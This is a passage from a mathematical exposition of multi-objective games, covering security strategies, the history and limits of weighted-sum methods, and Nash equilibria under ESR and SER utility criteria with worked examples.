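The opponent's strategy no longer appears, and the constraints are linear in $p$ and $v$ together. In *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Pareto-Optimal Security Strategies*, Ghose proved that all the security strategies can be found by putting positive weights on the floors, and that finitely many sets of weights are enough. By contrast, finding all the Pareto equilibria of the rehearsal-room game requires a continuum of weights.

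Voorneveld showed in *Pareto-optimal security strategies as minimax strategies of a standard matrix game* (1999) that security strategies are the optimal strategies of certain ordinary zero-sum games. Each column of the new matrix stands for a list of answers, one per criterion, so $n$ columns and $K$ criteria become $n^K$ columns. For the diagonal game with weights $w$ and $1-w$, the new matrix is:

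| Answer on criterion 1, answer on criterion 2 | first, first | first, second | second, first | second, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player: first action** | $w$ | $w$ | 0 | 0 |
| **Row player: second action** | 0 | $1-w$ | 0 | $1-w$ |

The third column contains only zeros, so the value is 0 and every strategy of the row player is optimal. All of these strategies have security level $(0,0)$, so security levels don't distinguish a coin toss from a pure action. But the column of zeros represents an opponent who takes his second action for criterion 1 and his first for criterion 2, while the real opponent has to take the same action for both. Against a coin toss, the row player's two expected payoffs always add up to 1/2, so the opponent can never hold both to zero.

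In some games the opponent does act on each criterion separately. Puerto and Perea (2014), in *On two solution concepts in a class of multicriteria games*, describe two competing companies that care about profit and public image. The first decides only whether to advertise. The second decides whether to advertise, which affects profits, and independently whether to raise, keep or cut its factory's emissions, which affects both companies' images. The first company's worst cases on profit and image can therefore happen together, so its security level is exact. If it advertises, it loses no profit and at most half a unit of image, but if it doesn't, it can lose a full unit of each.

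Security levels also suit a player who must meet a separate minimum on each criterion and counts any shortfall as failure. In the diagonal game, no strategy guarantees her a positive average on both criteria, even with repetition, because an opponent who always takes his second action keeps the first criterion at zero.

Security strategies can be far too cautious for a player who merely doesn't know her exchange rate between the criteria. If we add a third action to the diagonal game that pays her $(0.1,0.1)$ whatever the opponent does, that action becomes her only security strategy. But unless one criterion counts at least about eight times as much as the other, some mixture of her first two actions guarantees her a higher weighted payoff.

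Fernandez, Puerto and Monroy (1998) also point out that the floors apply to expected values, so a player who randomises and plays only once may still receive payoffs below them.

### Comparing sets of possible results

Hamel and Löhne (2017), in *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs*, compare strategies by sets of payoff vectors instead of taking the worst case separately on each criterion. They assign to each strategy $p$ of the maximising player the set $V(p)$ of all vectors that the opponent can give her, together with every vector at least as good on every criterion. She prefers $p$ to $p'$ if $V(p)$ is a proper subset of $V(p')$, because the opponent then has fewer bad results to choose from. A strategy is optimal if no other strategy is preferred to it. With one criterion, the optimal strategies are von Neumann's.

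In the diagonal game, $V(p)$ consists of the vectors on or above the segment from $(p,0)$ to $(0,1-p)$. Lowering $p$ reduces the most she can get on the first criterion and raises the most she can get on the second, so no two of these sets are nested when $0<p<1$. Every strategy that randomises is therefore optimal. The two pure actions are not, because the opponent can hold her to $(0,0)$ against either one. Comparing these sets rules out slightly more than comparing security levels, which does not exclude the pure actions.

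Instead of a single value, Hamel and Löhne use the set of vectors that belong to $V(p)$ for every $p$. For the diagonal game, these are exactly the vectors with $\sqrt a+\sqrt b\ge1$, so over many plays she can approach vectors that no single strategy achieves in one play. This set does not always match the vectors she can approach. If a lone player chooses between (1,0) and (0,1), the set-valued construction gives all vectors with both entries at least 1, which she cannot reach however often she plays.

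Hamel and Löhne also give a game in which an optimal strategy is not a best reply for any positive weights. Stated as the row player's gains, it is:

| | Column player: first action | Column player: second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: first action** | (0,0) | (-3,3) |
| **Row player: second action** | (3,-3) | (0,0) |
| **Row player: third action** | (-1,-1) | (-1,-1) |

The third action gives her $-1$ on each criterion for certain. Any strategy that puts positive probability on the first two actions lets the opponent push some criterion below $-1$, so the third action is optimal in their sense. But if she knew the opponent's $q$, she could take her first action with probability $q$ and her second otherwise, and expect $(0,0)$. The third action therefore appears in no Pareto equilibrium. By Blackwell's condition, she can also bring her average payoff to $(0,0)$ in repeated play,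 so she has no reason to accept the sure loss there.

The third action suits someone who plays once, doesn't know her weights and expects the worst from her opponent. She loses 1 whatever her weights are, if they sum to 1. If she instead tosses a coin between the first two actions, her expected loss is at most $1.5\,|2w-1|$, which exceeds 1 only if one criterion has more than 5/6 of the weight. Both strategies are optimal in Hamel and Löhne's sense, and to choose between them she needs at least a rough idea of how unequal her weights could be.

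## Why early work relied on weighted sums

For about fifty years after Shapley's 1956 paper, most authors who analysed games with vector payoffs used weighted sums of the criteria, though several knew that real preferences might take another form. They had four good reasons for using weights, but each holds only under certain conditions. The meaning an author gave the weights also matters.

### Two things a weight can mean

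A weight can be a claim about what a player wants. An analyst who counts a unit of delay twice as heavily as a unit of losses is claiming that the general would accept two units of losses to avoid one unit of delay. Rigby's analysts had to make several such claims that they didn't believe.

Weights can also describe a player who has no exchange rate between payoffs. Shapley, who used them this way, assumed that players could rank payoff vectors only partially. He described a partial ranking as the overlap of several complete ones, so that a player prefers one vector to another only if all the complete rankings agree. Every choice of positive weights gives a complete ranking, and the overlap of all these rankings is Pareto dominance. The player need not hold any of these weights. Park (2020), in *Decision Making and Games with Vector Outcomes*, gives general conditions under which a cone of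 acceptable changes corresponds to a set of utilities in this way.

Later authors often merge the two uses of weights. Shapley defined his equilibria by dominance between expected payoff vectors and used weights only to find them, but Rădulescu and colleagues write that he characterised equilibria for linear utility functions. Because his definition uses dominance, his set also includes the equilibria of players who value their average payoffs by some other function that rises with every criterion.

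### What each author assumed

Contini (1966) started with a general two-player game and ended with a single player facing nature, whose probabilities she knows. Nishizaki describes two versions of the problem. In one, the player maximises her expected payoff vector. In the other, she sets a goal for each criterion and maximises the probability of meeting them all at once. This second objective is an expected utility, with a utility of 1 when an outcome meets every goal and 0 otherwise, and in general no weighted sum can replace it. A non-linear utility therefore appeared early, but Contini could handle it easily because nature does not respond to the player, so no equilibrium is needed.

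Zeleny (1975), in *Games with multiple payoffs*, objected to the assumption of a "single dimensional payoff", since a real decision may affect cost, time, quality and safety together. Zeleny still combined each vector of payoffs into a weighted sum, with weights that could vary, because this made the problem a linear program. In games between two opposed players, the method uses the same weights for both, so it misses the equilibria that require different ones.

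Zeleny also found the set of undominated solutions too large to be helpful, and proposed choosing the one closest to the ideal point, the vector of the highest values each criterion can reach. Suppose a musician's rival books the morning with probability 3/4. Her ideal point is $(1,3/4)$, and she can attain the vectors $(p,\,3/4-p/2)$. In straight-line distance, the closest is at $p=4/5$, which gives her $(0.8,0.35)$. A weighted sum would never single out this point, because it is best only when the weight on freshness is 1/3, and then every $p$ is equally good. However, the closest point depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If she records quiet in units half the size, it moves to $p=1/2$.

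Hannan (1982), in *On "Games with multiple payoffs"*, corrected an error in one of Zeleny's numerical examples, whose solution turned out to be a mixed strategy. Mixed solutions make it harder to divide the possible weights into a few regions with one strategy each. In the zero-sum game with $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ on the diagonal, if the first criterion has weight $w$, the optimal strategy plays the first action with probability $1-w$, so each weight gives a different solution.

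Bergstresser and Yu came closest to dropping the assumption of linear utility in their 1977 paper, *Domination Structures and Multicriteria Problems in N-Person Games*. They use domination structures, which specify for each outcome which changes make it worse, and warn that reducing several criteria to one can lose crucial information unless these structures are more general than the usual ones. Rădulescu and colleagues note that Bergstresser and Yu discuss non-linear utility but assume linear utility for the analysis and take their solutions from the trade-off games.

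Borm, Tijs and van den Aarssen (1988) dropped the assumption that the two players have opposed interests. They proved that equilibria exist under linear utility and studied how the solutions change with the payoffs. Zhao, whose model allows any number of players, proved existence by giving every criterion the same weight. Zhao used the equal weights as a device for the proof and did not suggest that the players care equally about every criterion.

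In *Multiple Criteria Games*, Wierzbicki (1992) argued that in realistic situations we often don't know how a player combines the criteria, but we need some way to combine them to compute anything, so the combination serves "only as a tool of analysis". Wierzbicki then asked why the tool had to be a weighted sum, and proposed a different function.

Even so, weighted sums remained standard. The 2005 method of Lozovanu, Solomon and Zelikovsky solves the trade-off game for every set of weights that sums to 1. Rădulescu and colleagues also mention two later works that assume linear utility, a 2013 method by Lozan and Ungureanu for computing whole sets of equilibria and 2017 work by Igarashi and Roijers on asking players about their preferences while searching for an equilibrium.

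### Weights find every equilibrium if players can randomise

The strongest reason for using weighted sums is Shapley's theorem. It shows that in a finite game with mixed strategies, an analyst can find every Pareto equilibrium by considering all positive weights.

The theorem depends on randomising, which makes every weighted average of the pure actions' payoff vectors achievable in expectation. Without it, weighted sums can miss undominated actions. The baker's three orders are worth $(4,0)$, $(0,4)$ and $(1.5,1.5)$, and no weights select the third, although neither of the others dominates it. This requires at least three actions, because with only two, an action that the other doesn't dominate is always best for some positive weights.

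Wierzbicki's function also works in this case. The analyst chooses an aspiration point $r$, which lists a target for each criterion, and a small positive number $\varepsilon$, and gives the payoff vector $u$ the score

$$s(u,r)=\min_k\,(u_k-r_k)+\varepsilon\sum_k (u_k-r_k).$$

The first term is the result on the criterion that falls furthest short of its target (or exceeds it by least), and the second rises as results on the others improve. With the aspiration point $(1.5,1.5)$, the split order scores 0 and every other order scores $-1.5+\varepsilon$, so the split order scores highest whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1.5.

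Wierzbicki proved that when each player maximises such a score, any Nash equilibrium is a Pareto equilibrium in which no player can gain more than $1+1/\varepsilon$ units on one criterion for each unit lost on another. Conversely, every Pareto equilibrium with that bound is a Nash equilibrium under these scores if the players' payoffs at that equilibrium are used as their aspiration points. The result holds for discrete choices as well as for mixed strategies. It doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists, and a game restricted to pure strategies may have none.

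Because of the limits of weighted sums, Rădulescu and colleagues consider "Pareto" too loose a term for equilibria when all utility functions are linear, and would prefer to call them "convex". In their 2019 survey, they make a similar distinction for sets of solutions. A convex coverage set contains a best solution for every linear utility function, while the Pareto front contains every undominated solution. For the baker's pure orders, the convex coverage set contains only flour and sugar, and the Pareto front contains all three orders. If he can randomise and cares about average payoffs, mixtures of flour and sugar generate the whole front.

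The name "convex" would therefore be useful for equilibria in pure strategies, where the two sets differ. In Shapley's setting the two sets are the same, and "Pareto" describes his definition better because that definition does not use weights.

### Average utility and utility of the average agree

A second reason is that, with weighted sums, it makes no difference whether a player cares about a single play or about her average over many. Write $P(a)$ for the probability of the combination of actions $a$. Then

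$$\underbrace{\sum_a P(a)\sum_k w_k u_k(a)}_{\text{average utility (ESR)}}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\sum_a P(a)\,u_k(a)}_{\text{utility of the average (SER)}},$$

because we can add up the same finite set of terms in either order. The two criteria therefore rank all strategies alike and give the same equilibria.

Only linear functions have this property in general. If a utility function $f$ gives the same result in both orders for every lottery, then for any two vectors $a$ and $b$ and any probability $\lambda$,

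$$f(\lambda a+(1-\lambda)b)=\lambda f(a)+(1-\lambda)f(b),$$

which means that $f$ is a weighted sum plus a constant. An analyst who doesn't want to ask which kind of player she is dealing with has to assume linear utility.

Weighted sums are convenient for the analyst, but that is no reason to think that players have linear utility. The survey by Rădulescu and colleagues describes commuters who must keep their travel costs within a monthly budget, and others who cannot be late on any day. The first group cares about averages and the second about each trip, and neither has linear utility.

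In the taxi-and-train game, suppose one commuter has a budget of 250 for 20 working days, and the other always takes the train. A taxi then costs the first commuter 20 a day and the train 5. If she wants to travel as fast as her budget allows, she takes the taxi on 10 days and the train on the other 10, which costs exactly 250. A commuter with a fixed exchange rate between time and money would take the taxi every day or never, unless her rate made her indifferent between the two.

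Early papers rarely stated whether they used ESR or SER. Rădulescu and colleagues point out that researchers usually applied the weights directly to the payoffs in the game's table, which corresponds to average utility (ESR). Research on single agents that learn from several rewards mostly used the utility of the average (SER) instead. The two are equal when utility is linear, so neither group needed to distinguish them.

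### Existing theorems and solvers apply

When Shapley wrote his paper, Nash's existence theorem was six years old, and linear programming could already solve zero-sum games. Shapley wanted to characterise the new equilibria "in terms of ordinary equilibrium-point theory". Weighted sums achieved this immediately and let later authors use the same tools. Somasundaram and Baras remark that the link between these equilibria and linear programs with variable weights appears repeatedly in the literature.

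If a player cares about a single play, any utility function leads to an ordinary game and works just as well as a weighted sum. Weighted sums are easier to compute with only when players value their average payoffs, because a non-linear function of those averages is not linear in a player's own probabilities.

The borrowed theorems also have conditions that a sum of criteria may fail even when each criterion meets them. Zhao assumes that each payoff is quasi-concave (never lower between two of a player's own strategies than at the worse of the two), and treats their equally weighted sum as quasi-concave too in the existence proof. Suppose a player chooses $x$ between 0 and 1, and her two payoffs are $\max(0,1-4x)$ and $\max(0,4x-3)$. Each is quasi-concave, but their sum is 1 at $x=0$ and $x=1$ and 0 at $x=1/2$. Her only best replies are $x=0$ and $x=1$, which don't form a convex set, so Kakutani's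 theorem doesn't apply. Assuming concave payoffs would fix the proof. Finite games are not affected, because each player's expected payoffs are linear in her own mixed strategy.

Wierzbicki made the more practical complaint that the solution jumps as the weights change, even when the attainable set is a polytope. Against a rival who books the morning with probability 3/4, a musician always comes in the evening if the weight on freshness is just below 1/3, and always in the morning if it is just above. An analyst cannot reach the options in between by adjusting the weights gradually.

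With aspiration points she can. If the targets are $r_1$ for freshness and $r_2$ for quiet and $\varepsilon$ is small, the best reply is

$$p=\tfrac12+\tfrac23\,(r_1-r_2),$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Raising the freshness target by 0.03 therefore raises $p$ by 0.02. The price is a harder computation, because the score has kinks and ordinary methods based on derivatives don't apply at them.

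### The analyst can leave the weights open

The fourth reason is that weights need not be known in advance. Rigby thought the theory would have helped his group ask sharper questions about the exchange rate and discard pairs of strategies that were unsuitable or required extreme weights. He also counted the free weights that give the set of equilibria its dimension. If each payoff vector has $K+1$ entries, the two players in Shapley and Rigby have $2K$ free weights in total.

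A list of possible solutions can help a player who doesn't know her own weights. The 2019 survey gives the example of a patient with a serious illness, who would find it very difficult to say in advance how she would trade every possible chance of a cure against every possible side effect. She may still be able to choose once she sees the treatments worth considering.

This works less well when several players choose from their own lists. Wierzbicki points out that if one player chooses an equilibrium without telling the others, the others will almost inevitably choose different ones. Their combined strategies are then usually not an equilibrium, and the outcome is often worse than any of them expected.

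Wierzbicki illustrates the danger with two countries that fish the same sea. Each cares about this season's catch and a broader national interest, which also includes the cost of fishing and the value of the fish left for next season. The model has a large set of equilibria in which both countries serve their broader interests fairly well, and a smaller one in which both overfish. Suppose they start in the large set, and one country's fishers send out more boats to increase their catch. The other country's fishers insist on catching as much, and after a few rounds both countries are stuck in the smaller set, with few fish left. If each country sees the other's move as hostile, it will probably retaliate, although the original problem was that neither knew the other's priorities.

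Leaving the weights open is therefore a good way to describe what might happen, but it doesn't tell the players how to coordinate. Anyone who fixes the weights to get a single answer is again making a claim about what the players want.

### A player as a set of bargaining factions

A third way to understand weights is as the result of bargaining inside an organisation. In *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations* (2005), John Roemer assigns each criterion to one faction of an organisation such as a political party, a firm or a trade union. A Pareto equilibrium is then a situation in which no organisation can change its strategy to help one faction without hurting another.

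Roemer's factions reach the weighted Nash bargaining solution. Their disagreement point $d$, as De Marco and Morgan describe it, is the payoff vector from a fixed status quo strategy. Against the other players' strategies, the factions choose the attainable vector $u$ that maximises

$$\prod_k (u_k-d_k)^{\beta_k},$$

where $\beta_k$ is the bargaining power of faction $k$.

Shapley's weights give a short proof that suitable powers produce any Pareto equilibrium at which every faction gains from agreement. Let $v$ be the organisation's payoff vector at the equilibrium and $w$ its positive weights from Shapley's theorem. Let the powers $\beta_k$ be proportional to $w_k(v_k-d_k)$. The logarithm of the product is concave, and its slope at $v$ in the direction of criterion $k$ is $\beta_k/(v_k-d_k)$, which is proportional to $w_k$. Any attainable vector that improved the product would therefore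 have a higher weighted sum than $v$, which is impossible because $v$ maximises that sum.

In this account, bargaining within each organisation determines the weights, which depend on what the other organisations do. Suppose each musician in the rehearsal-room game is really a band, with one faction that wants to be fresh and another that wants quiet. The factions have equal power, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. The band then maximises the product of its average freshness and quiet, and against a rival who comes in the morning with probability 3/4, it behaves like the single musician with that utility function. If the rival came in the morning with a different probability, the implied weight would change.

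| Rival's probability of coming in the morning | Band's probability of coming in the morning | Implied weight on freshness |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 9/16 | 4/9 |

An observer who saw the band in the first situation could correctly describe its behaviour with a weight of 1/3 on freshness. But if she treated that weight as the band's fixed preference, she would predict that it always comes in the evening when the rival's probability rises to 0.9. It would still come in the morning more than half the time, even though the factions' goals and power had not changed.

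## Equilibria when preferences are known and not linear

If we know that two bands each maximise the product of freshness and quiet, we can give each band that utility function and look for Nash equilibria without searching over weights. The equilibria depend on whether the bands care about single sessions (average utility, ESR) or about their averages over sessions (utility of the average, SER). Let $f_i$ be player $i$'s utility function.

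- A profile $x$ is a **Nash equilibrium under ESR** if $\mathrm{ESR}_i(y_i,x_{-i})\le\mathrm{ESR}_i(x)$ for every player $i$ and every mixed strategy $y_i$.
- A profile $x$ is a **Nash equilibrium under SER** if $\mathrm{SER}_i(y_i,x_{-i})\le\mathrm{SER}_i(x)$ for every player $i$ and every mixed strategy $y_i$.

When every $f_i$ is a weighted sum, both definitions give the Nash equilibria of the trade-off game.

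Every finite game has an equilibrium under ESR. As Rădulescu and colleagues showed in 2020, applying $f_i$ to each payoff vector in the table gives an ordinary finite game with one number per player, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. The functions need not be continuous or increasing, because only their values at finitely many outcomes matter.

This shortcut is not available under SER. Nash's proof requires every mixture of two best replies to be a best reply, which can fail when a player applies her utility to average payoffs. If her utility is $u_1^2+u_2^2$, she values both $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ at 10, but a coin toss between them gives the average $(2,2)$, which she values at 8. Her best replies can therefore be two isolated points, and a small change in the other player's strategy can make her jump from one to the other.

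### The balancing game

Rădulescu and colleagues turned this into a game with no SER equilibrium. Each of two players chooses 0, 1 or 2. If the choices are $i$ and $j$, both players receive the same vector, $(4-i-j,\;i+j)$.

| | Player two: 0 | Player two: 1 | Player two: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player one: 0** | (4,0) | (3,1) | (2,2) |
| **Player one: 1** | (3,1) | (2,2) | (1,3) |
| **Player one: 2** | (2,2) | (1,3) | (0,4) |

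Player one likes lopsided averages and has utility $f_1(u)=u_1^2+u_2^2$. Player two likes balanced ones and has utility $f_2(u)=u_1u_2$.

Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the players' average choices, which can be any numbers from 0 to 2, and let $s=m_1+m_2$. The expected vector is $(4-s,\,s)$, so

$$\mathrm{SER}_1=8+2(s-2)^2,\qquad \mathrm{SER}_2=4-(s-2)^2.$$

Player one wants $s$ as far from 2 as possible, and player two wants it to be exactly 2. Whatever $m_1$ is, player two can choose $m_2=2-m_1$, so $s$ must equal 2 in any equilibrium. But player one can then switch to always choosing 0, which makes $(s-2)^2$ equal to $(2-m_2)^2$, or to always choosing 2, which makes it $m_2^2$. At least one of these is 1 or more, so player one gains at least 2. Therefore no equilibrium exists. The argument also holds without the middle action, since a player can reach every average from 0 to 2 by mixing the other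 two.

Rădulescu and colleagues also had two simple learning programs play the game for 10,000 rounds, and repeated this 100 times. The programs never settled and kept moving among a few combinations of actions, mostly ones that give $(2,2)$.

By contrast, every profile is a Pareto equilibrium. The two entries of each payoff vector sum to 4, so whatever a player gains on one criterion she loses on the other, and no attainable vector dominates another. An analyst who knew only the payoff vectors could not rule out any profile, but she would be wrong to infer that play must settle on one of them.

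If the same players care about single rounds, the game does have an equilibrium. Player two always chooses 1, and player one tosses a coin between 0 and 2. Player one gets 10 from either of those actions and 8 from choosing 1, while player two gets 3 from choosing 1 and an average of 2 from 0 or 2. Under SER player one would switch to always choosing 0, because that produces $(3,1)$, worth 10, while the coin toss produces the average $(2,2)$, worth 8.

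### Which utility functions guarantee an equilibrium

The problem in the balancing game is that player one prefers extremes. Ropke and colleagues proved that an SER equilibrium exists if every player's utility function is continuous and quasi-concave, meaning that a mixture of two vectors has at least as much utility as the worse of the two. Examples include the smaller of two entries, the product of non-negative entries and any weighted sum. Players with such utility functions like balance or are indifferent to it.

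The proof builds a new game in which each mixed strategy of the old game counts as a single choice and player $i$ receives $f_i(u_i(x))$. Each player now has infinitely many choices, but they form a closed, bounded and convex set, and payoffs vary continuously. Since the expected vector is linear in a player's own strategy, for any two of her strategies $y$ and $z$,

$$f_i\big(u_i(\lambda y+(1-\lambda)z,\,x_{-i})\big)=f_i\big(\lambda u_i(y,x_{-i})+(1-\lambda)u_i(z,x_{-i})\big)\ \ge\ \min\big\{f_i(u_i(y,x_{-i})),\,f_i(u_i(z,x_{-i}))\big\}.$$

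Her payoff in the new game is therefore quasi-concave in her own choice. By a standard theorem, the new game then has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and this is a mixed SER equilibrium of the old game. The reduction also makes the non-existence result less surprising. Games with infinitely many choices often have no equilibrium without randomising, and here each choice is already a randomisation over choices in the old game, so the players cannot randomise further.

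One might hope that two players who both like extremes would also be easy to satisfy, since neither wants to mix. Ropke and colleagues rule this out with a two-by-two game in which both players have utility $u_1^2+u_2^2$, which is strictly convex:

| | Column player: A | Column player: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: A** | (2,0) ; (1,0) | (1,0) ; (0,2) |
| **Row player: B** | (0,1) ; (2,0) | (0,2) ; (0,1) |

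A player with a strictly convex utility function randomises only between actions that give her the same expected vector, since otherwise the best single action gives her higher utility than the mixture. If the column player takes A with probability $q$, the row player expects $(1+q,0)$ from A and $(0,2-q)$ from B. If the row player takes A with probability $p$, the column player expects $(2-p,0)$ from A and $(0,1+p)$ from B. The two vectors are never equal for either player, so neither randomises in an equilibrium. In each of the four pure profiles, one player can raise her utility from 1 to 4 by switching.

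This utility function rises with each entry as long as payoffs are non-negative, so requiring players to want more of everything doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Lin and colleagues adapt the game to make the same point for payoffs between 0 and 1. As in the balancing game, every profile is a Pareto equilibrium, because any mixture of $(1+q,0)$ and $(0,2-q)$ is undominated.

Under ESR the table becomes a version of matching pennies, in which both players toss a coin and get 2.5 on average. A row player who cares about average payoffs would get 1.125 from tossing the coin, compared with 2.25 from playing either action alone.

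### When pure equilibria coincide

If the payoffs at each outcome are not random, as Ropke and colleagues assume, a pure profile always yields the same payoff vector, which is also its average, so ESR and SER give it the same value. Their paper uses this to compare the pure equilibria under the two criteria.

Every pure equilibrium under SER is also one under ESR. No player at an SER equilibrium gains by switching to another single action, and under ESR a mixed deviation is worth the average of its single actions, so it can't help either. The converse can fail because under SER a mixture may be worth more than any of its parts. It holds if every utility function is quasi-convex, meaning that it never values a mixture of two vectors more highly than the better of the two. The pure equilibria under SER and ESR are then the same, and an analyst can find them all by checking the cells of the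 ordinary game that ESR produces. With more criteria, converting to that game takes longer, but the search does not.

Without that condition, the two criteria may have no equilibrium in common. In an example from the same paper, both players receive $(1,0)$ if both choose A, $(0,1)$ if they choose differently and $(-10,0)$ if both choose B. Their utility is $0.1u_1+u_1u_2$, with negative entries counted as zero in the product. Under ESR, A is better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose A, which gives each a utility of 0.1. Under SER, if one player always chooses A and the other chooses A with probability $p$, the average payoff is $(p,1-p)$. Its utility is $1.1p-p^2$, which is highest at $p=0.55$. These strategies with $p=0.55$ are an SER equilibrium and give each player a utility of 0.3025.

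Mixed deviations are easy to overlook under SER, as a third game from Rădulescu and colleagues shows. Both players again receive the same payoff vector, and they have the same utilities as in the balancing game.

| | Player two: L | Player two: M | Player two: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player one: L** | (4,1) | (1,2) | (2,1) |
| **Player one: M** | (3,1) | (3,2) | (1,2) |
| **Player one: R** | (1,2) | (2,1) | (1,3) |

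The paper lists all three profiles on the diagonal as SER equilibria. At each one, neither player gains by switching to another single action, but only the middle one is still an equilibrium when players can randomise. Against L, player two can play M one time in six, which turns $(4,1)$ into $(3.5,\,7/6)$ and raises the product from 4 to about 4.08. Against R, playing M one time in four turns $(1,3)$ into $(1.25,2.5)$ and raises the product from 3 to 3.125. Player one doesn't want to change action in response, so near each of these two profiles there is a true equilibrium in which player two randomises. Checking the cells isn't enough because player two's product is not quasi-convex.

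Players in the same game can also use different criteria. Ropke and colleagues describe a shared gym with one treadmill and some weights, where an occasional visitor cares about each workout and an athlete cares about her average over the season. Payoffs measure cardiovascular fitness and strength. The visitor's utility is $u_1^2+u_2$, and running is better for him whatever the athlete does. When he runs, the athlete gets $(4,1)$ from running and $(1,4)$ from lifting, and her utility is the product of the two payoffs. She does best to alternate evenly, which gives her an average of $(2.5,2.5)$ and a utility of 6.25. An analyst who assumed that she also valued each workout separately would predict that she always does the same exercise, for a utility of 4.

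A pure SER equilibrium remains an equilibrium if any number of players use ESR instead. With quasi-convex utilities, the pure equilibria are the same whichever criterion each player uses, so an analyst can find them without knowing who uses which.

### Shapley's weights as a gradient

A game with a Pareto equilibrium may have no stable profile for players with given utilities, but Pareto equilibrium does limit which profiles can be stable. If each player's utility rises with every Pareto improvement in her average vector, every SER equilibrium is a Pareto equilibrium, because a player who could reach a dominating vector would gain by deviating. If utility is certain to rise only when every entry improves, an SER equilibrium may be only a weak Pareto equilibrium. For example, a baker whose utility is the smaller of her two average stocks gains nothing by moving from $(1,1)$ to $(1,2)$.

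Conversely, since a positive weighted sum is itself a utility function of this kind, Shapley's theorem implies that every Pareto equilibrium is an SER equilibrium for some choice of increasing utilities. The set of Pareto equilibria is therefore exactly the union of the SER equilibria over all such choices. Non-linear utilities add no equilibria beyond those found with weighted sums, but a particular choice of them may have no SER equilibrium.

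If the utility functions are differentiable, we can also read the weights off them. Take an SER equilibrium $x$, let $v=u_i(x)$ be player $i$'s vector and let $S$ be her attainable set. For any $s$ in $S$, the set also contains the whole segment from $v$ to $s$, because it is convex. Moving along the segment can't raise her utility, so

$$f_i\big(v+t(s-v)\big)\le f_i(v)\quad\text{for } 0\le t\le 1.$$

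The left-hand side therefore has a slope of zero or less at $t=0$, which means that

$$\nabla f_i(v)\cdot(s-v)\le 0,\quad\text{or}\quad w\cdot s\le w\cdot v\ \text{ with } w=\nabla f_i(v).$$

Her strategy is a best reply in the trade-off game whose weights are the partial derivatives of her utility at $v$. If these are all positive, they are weights of the kind given by Shapley's theorem. The athlete's partial derivatives at $(2.5,2.5)$ are both 2.5, so she weights the two criteria equally there. Under equal weights, running and lifting are worth the same to her, since $4+1=1+4$.

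An increasing function can have a partial derivative of zero at a point, and then the weights given by the gradient are non-negative but not all positive. Suppose a lone player with utility $u_1^2+u_2^2$ chooses between $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. She takes $(2,0)$, where her gradient is $(4,0)$. Equal positive weights also support this choice, but differentiating her utility doesn't give them.

The gradient condition is necessary for an SER equilibrium and not always sufficient. In the balancing game, whenever the average is $(2,2)$, player one's gradient is $(4,4)$. With equal weights all her replies tie, so the condition holds, yet $(2,2)$ is the worst vector she could have. The condition is sufficient if $f_i$ is concave, because a concave function lies below its tangents:

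$$f_i(s)\ \le\ f_i(v)+\nabla f_i(v)\cdot(s-v)\ \le\ f_i(v).$$

With concave, differentiable utilities, a profile is an SER equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the trade-off game whose weights are the gradients at that profile. The weights are part of the solution, so an analyst can't fix them before solving the game. The product is not concave, but its logarithm is concave and ranks positive vectors in the same way, so the result also covers the athlete and the bands.

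### Why the inclusion fails under ESR

A player who cares about single outcomes can end up outside the Pareto set, as the baker with three possible orders did. This can happen even if her utility rises strictly with every entry. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a player has three actions with payoffs $(0.4,0.4)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and her utility is $\sqrt{u_1}+\sqrt{u_2}$. Under ESR she takes the first action, which has a utility of about 1.26, because the other two have a utility of 1 each. But tossing a coin between those two gives the average payoff $(0.5,0.5)$, which is higher in both entries.

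Part of the inclusion still holds for pure equilibria. If utilities are quasi-convex and strictly increasing, a pure ESR equilibrium is also an SER equilibrium and therefore a Pareto equilibrium. The equilibrium must be pure because a player with a convex utility may prefer to gamble when a rival randomises, as in the game with the small chance of a 10. In an ESR equilibrium with any strictly increasing utilities, no player uses an action if another does at least as well on every criterion against every combination of actions the others play with positive probability, and better in at least one of these cases. This condition rules out far fewer actions than comparing average payoffs does.

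Lin and colleagues conclude that solutions based on utility functions suit multi-step games less well than Pareto equilibria do, because equilibria can fail to exist under SER and players can make dominated choices under ESR. They add that a policy computed for one utility function may stop being an equilibrium when the function changes. This is a good reason to work with Pareto equilibria while preferences are unknown, but the first two arguments are weaker. A Pareto equilibrium always exists in the balancing game, but the two players described there would leave every one of them. And a baker who must bake today makes no mistake by choosing a dominated average. When the analyst knows the players' utilities, ignoring them provides guarantees only by making the problem easier.

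### Committing to a strategy at random

An outside device can restore an equilibrium by coordinating the players. Rădulescu and colleagues adapt Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which a device privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. In the balancing game, their device always recommends 1 to player two, and recommends 0 to player one with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4. Each player judges her average payoffs given the recommendation she received. This suits cases where a recommendation lasts for several decisions, such as an electricity price fixed for an hour while households decide every ten minutes whether to run an appliance.

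Neither player gains by switching to another single action. But player two could randomise evenly between 1 and 2 and raise the product from 3.75 to 4, so these odds give an equilibrium only if players can't randomise when they disobey. Even odds between 0 and 2 give an equilibrium even if players can randomise, since player two's average is then already $(2,2)$. If the recommendations change every round and players value their overall averages, no device helps, because each player can ignore it and the original argument applies.

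Another way is to let players randomise once over their strategies and then stick to the result. Röpke, Groenland and colleagues call this a hierarchical strategy in *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (2023). Suppose a player with utility $u_1^2+u_2^2$ tosses a coin once to choose between always getting $(3,1)$ and always getting $(1,3)$. Her utility is 10 either way. If she tossed the coin every round, her average payoff would be $(2,2)$ and her utility 8. Every finite game with continuous utilities has an equilibrium in hierarchical strategies, by a theorem that I. L. Glicksberg proved in 1952 for games with infinitely many choices.

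The balancing game without its middle action shows how this differs from ESR:

| | Player one | Player two | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ESR equilibrium** | tosses a coin between 0 and 2 every round | tosses a coin between 0 and 2 every round | 12 and 2 |
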